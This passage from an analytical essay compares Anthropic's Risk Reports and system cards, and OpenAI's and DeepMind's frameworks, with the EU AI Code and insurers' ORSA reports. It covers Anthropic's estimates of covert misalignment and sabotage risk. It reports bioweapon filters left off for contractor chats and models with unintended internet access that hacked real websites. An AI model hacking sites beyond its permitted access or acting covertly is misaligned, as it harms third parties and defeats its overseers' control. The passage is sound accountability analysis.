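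The reasoning behind this rating has a structure that an actuary would recognise. Anthropic divides the risk into misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up across a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. It then breaks each part down in the same way:

expected harm = probability × harm if it happens × share of the harm not prevented

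An insurer can put numbers into a formula like this. If a storm has a 5% chance of happening in a given year and would cost €40 million, of which reinsurance would pay three-quarters, the insurer's expected cost is 0.05 × €40 million × 0.25, or €500,000 a year. Anthropic instead argues for each term in words. For example, it considers harm from known misalignment low and thinks its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. thezvi accepts that the formula is true by definition but doubts it is much use, because nobody knows how to measure the terms.

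This objection is fair, but the formula at least shows where the argument could fail. Anthropic acknowledges that if the models were better at acting covertly than it believes, several of its other claims would fail too. Its claims together would support a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it was less certain than before. The difference works like a safety margin, although a reader cannot tell how much extra danger it allows for.

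### Who approves and reviews the reports

Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then approve it before sending it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose some of its directors. An insurer's board has a larger role, since it is supposed to steer and challenge the ORSA before approving the results.

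As an exception, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that other companies' models make its own contribution to the risk relatively small. This seems the right place for an extra check, because almost any company in a competitive market could make that argument.

Staff see more of the report than the public does. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and all staff with ordinary clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. These versions are quite close to the internal report that insurers must give their staff, which has no direct counterpart in the Code.

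Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request a review, but the Trust did not request one for the August report. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them for public comments within 30 days.

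METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February report's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR had access to some non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The claim could still be true, but a reader who had seen only Anthropic's report would have had more confidence in it than METR did. A supervisor might reach the same view of an insurer's ORSA report, but would normally tell the insurer in private.

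### Is the Risk Report nearer to an ORSA report?

The Risk Report is closer to an ORSA report than the Model Report is, mainly because it covers a company's models together, includes an overall judgement and is due even if the company has released nothing new. It can also contain bad news, because Anthropic undertakes to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it goes ahead. A Model Report that accompanies a release, by contrast, has to explain why the risks are acceptable.

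Both reports also affect decisions only loosely. Anthropic raised its risk rating in August without broadly slowing development, and Axios reported that the company had no plans to release Model 2. It is unclear whether Anthropic held the model back because of the risk assessment. thezvi suggests that Model 2 may be specialised for internal work, or that Anthropic may worry about speeding up its competitors.

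However, the Risk Report is no closer to insurance than the Model Report is in how adequacy is measured, because neither has an equivalent of capital.

The system card, then, is the document that describes one model. Anthropic publishes one with each new model family, covering the model's capabilities, known limitations, training, and safety test results. It is much closer than the Risk Report to what the Code requires in a Model Report, especially in how it describes the model and its evaluations. It also comes out at the right time, when the model is released. If Anthropic had released a model on 16 July 2026, the day after the August report's coverage date, the next regular Risk Report might not have been due until mid-February 2027, almost seven months later.

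A system card does not always settle whether the risk is acceptable. In the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automated AI research, and that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic explained in February 2026 that it had therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. A Model Report would have to include both the evidence in the system card and the argument in the risk report.

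The table below gives the nearest relatives of each document. None of the matches is exact.

| Anthropic's document | What it covers | Nearest under the Code | Nearest in insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary policy on catastrophic risk | Framework | ORSA policy |
| Frontier Compliance Framework | Tiers and mitigations for legal purposes | Framework | Risk-management policies and risk tolerance limits |
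| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Goals for better safeguards | Planned measures in the Framework and Model Report | Action plans in the ORSA record |
| Risk Report | All public models and some internal ones | Framework assessment, with parts of the Model Report | ORSA report |
| System card | One model or model family | Model Report | None |

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two developers' documents are closer to the Code's pair. Each developer has a standing framework and publishes reports on individual models, but neither appears to publish a regular assessment of all its models together.

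The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares several developers' policies with the Code's measures. It uses version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. The institute's companion document, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), compares their thresholds.

OpenAI defined two levels, High and Critical, for each type of risk. A model at the High level needed security controls and safeguards against misuse and misalignment. At the Critical level, OpenAI might also have to halt development. The definitions were mostly qualitative, and the Future of Life Institute found no clear link between them and particular tests or scores.

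This makes OpenAI's framework hard to use together with the system cards it publishes with major models. A reader can see which level OpenAI has assigned to a model and check whether the card describes the corresponding safeguards. But if a model scored 70% on a biology test, the reader could not tell from the framework whether that was enough for the High level. An ORSA policy can leave the same kind of gap, but the supervisor can ask the insurer for the missing figures.

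Google DeepMind also used qualitative thresholds, for models that would give significant help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation and two levels for AI research. A model reaches the first level if it substantially accelerates AI progress beyond the historical rate. The company publishes model cards and, for some models, a separate report comparing them with the framework's thresholds. Such a report is quite close to the risk assessment in a Model Report. The comparison of the two frameworks dates from November 2025, so later versions of both may be more specific.

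### Documents written for the Code

No developer seems to have published a Framework or a summary of a Model Report written specifically for the Code. The most complete public example may still be the one METR wrote for a hypothetical company.

The documents go to the AI Office in confidence, so developers may have filed them without the public knowing. A developer could argue that it need not publish a summary because its public framework and system cards already contain the same information.

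The Commission's information requests of August 2026 reveal little more about the filings, because the developers' answers do not appear to be public. The requests suggest that the AI Office wanted more detail on some subjects, although it might have sent them even if the filings were good. Insurance is no more open, because supervisors do not publish ORSA reports or their own questions about them.

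### Two studies of the frameworks

Because the filings are confidential, researchers have to work from what the companies publish. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for precedents for the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft. They searched the safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure. For most measures, they found passages from at least five companies.

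The study uses the draft Code for its comparison, although the Oxford page presenting it is dated 11 July 2025, a day after the Commission published the final version. It also does not assess whether any company would comply. A relevant quotation might describe a practice that fully meets a measure or merely mention the subject. The study is therefore good evidence that much of the Code grew out of subjects companies were already writing about, but weak evidence of what those companies did.

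A later evaluation is much more critical. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 on every criterion.

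| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every company's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The results for governance and risk analysis are the most relevant to insurance. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal audit, which every insurer must have. The companies also had most to gain from copying each other in governance, perhaps because they can draw on the experience of older industries. Risk analysis had the lowest ceiling. All the companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. An insurer's ORSA policy, by contrast, must refer to limits the board has approved.

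The low scores partly reflect the choice of criteria, which come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the evaluation. Other experts might weight the criteria differently. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it, so a company that does careful work but does not describe it could get a low score. Anthropic's 34% is for its policy before the February 2026 rewrite. The new version might score higher on reporting and lower on firm commitments.

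Their main conclusion still seems right. They think the frameworks may be more useful to companies for improving their own risk management than to outsiders who want to hold the companies to account, because so many commitments contain phrases such as "as appropriate". An ORSA policy is also mainly for internal use, but the supervisor can obtain the records behind it, whereas most readers of an AI developer's framework can't obtain the equivalent records.

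### Tracing one commitment

To check whether an insurer followed its ORSA policy, a supervisor could pick a rule from the policy and look for it in the ORSA report. A reader can do the same with Anthropic's filters against biological weapons.

The Responsible Scaling Policy includes a plan to "maintain or improve" the protections that Anthropic calls ASL-3. These protections apply to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. One protection is a set of *classifiers*, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. The classifiers must be at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic introduced. Trusted users can be exempt under access controls. The Roadmap contained much the same plan in February 2026.

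Under a second rule, when a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep the safeguard as described or track and report any noteworthy departure, generally in a later Risk Report.

In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with the biological-weapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also downgraded its own February safety verdict.

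Whether this broke the first rule depends partly on the contractors' status. If Anthropic had vetted and deliberately exempted them, the gap might fall under the exception for trusted users. The correction of the February verdict suggests that Anthropic did not regard the gap as an ordinary exemption. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the danger, since most probably had nothing to do with biology. Anthropic followed the second rule by disclosing the departure in its next regular report.

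Two other rules are easier to check because anyone can find a breach by comparing dates. Anthropic published the August report on the 14th, 30 days after its coverage date of 15 July, which is the longest gap the policy allows. The report also came out less than six months after version 3.0 took effect, so it was on time.

Nobody outside the company could have discovered the missing filters in the same way. A reader of the February report would have seen the safeguards described, with no sign that one of them was off for a large group of users. The reporting rule only works for problems that Anthropic notices and chooses to disclose. thezvi gives another example of how long noticing can take. In 141,006 test runs, Anthropic's models had internet access that the company had not intended, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a retrospective review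 prompted by events at OpenAI.

Anthropic has reported smaller lapses. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that rushed tests were worse. That may be true, but a reader could also see the change as relaxing a rule the company had just broken. An insurer that did the same would have to justify the new frequency in its ORSA policy.

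The policy also requires a third party to review about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. This review would be a good check on deadlines and approvals, but it might not have caught the missing filters because it covers procedures rather than outcomes. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the review.

The law may eventually provide a stronger incentive. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. Anthropic uses the Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with this law, so breaking a promise made only in the Responsible Scaling Policy would presumably not lead to a fine.

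The AI Office can trace a commitment of this kind more easily than the public can, because it can ask for a developer's detailed descriptions of its safeguards, much as an insurance supervisor can ask for the ORSA record. To find a gap like the one in the filters, it would have to ask which users each safeguard covers and request records showing when each one was switched on.
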